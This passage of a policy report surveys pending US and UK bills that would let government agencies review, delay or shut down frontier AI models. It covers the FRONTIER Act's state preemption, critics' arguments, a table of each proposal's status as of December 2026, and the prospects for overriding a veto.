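The Trump administration officially prefers voluntary arrangements, and in September Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. But the administration's treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 suggests that it objects less to delaying releases than to fixed rules about when it can delay them. A developer could reasonably prefer Gottheimer's 60-day limit to a request with no time limit.

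Critics who fear for American competitiveness have a stronger case against long reviews than short ones. In July, AISI measured a four-to-seven-month lead over Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks. Commercially, a two-month wait would use up about 30% to 50% of that lead. The technical lead would shrink much less, because the developer could keep working on its next model during the wait.

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported a June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act because she feared that 50 different state laws would leave America behind China (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). Her argument is for one national law, so it doesn't weaken the case for a national review.

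Other critics think such a law would give the industry too much. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that opponents of the June draft called it a "giveaway to the AI industry" because it blocked state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, said it would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from setting their own new duties on auditing, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risks, and its ban has no end date. If Congress set a weak standard, or the companies captured the federal regulator, states could not make up for it in those areas.

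Vague wording could weaken any of these powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes one framework for mandatory evaluation before release for attaching important legal consequences to "severe risk" without defining the term. The framework would have CAISI develop missing test methods later, together with the firms it was evaluating. The FRONTIER Act's figures for deaths and damage partly avoid the problem of definition, but they don't provide a way to measure the chance that a model will cause such harm.

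### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Who could hold back a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department, if the developer did not take part in testing | Introduced in 2025; not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Introduced in July 2026; 11 co-sponsors; under revision |
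| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, by shutdown order | Announced in July 2026; not passed |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, for up to 60 days or until the developer makes recommended changes | Introduced on 10 November; referred to two House committees |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government, in emergencies | Outline published on 19 November; not introduced |
| UK AI Safety and Security Bill | New regulator | Recommended by MPs on 18 November; no bill |

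Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy proposed the SAFE AI Act. It would combine safety frameworks and outside checks with a targeted emergency power, and states could adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Unpassed US bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help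 build new models with little human involvement.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed going much further, by pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm sees support in both parties for safety rules but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

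Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override. Losing Obernolte's support would make those votes harder to find.
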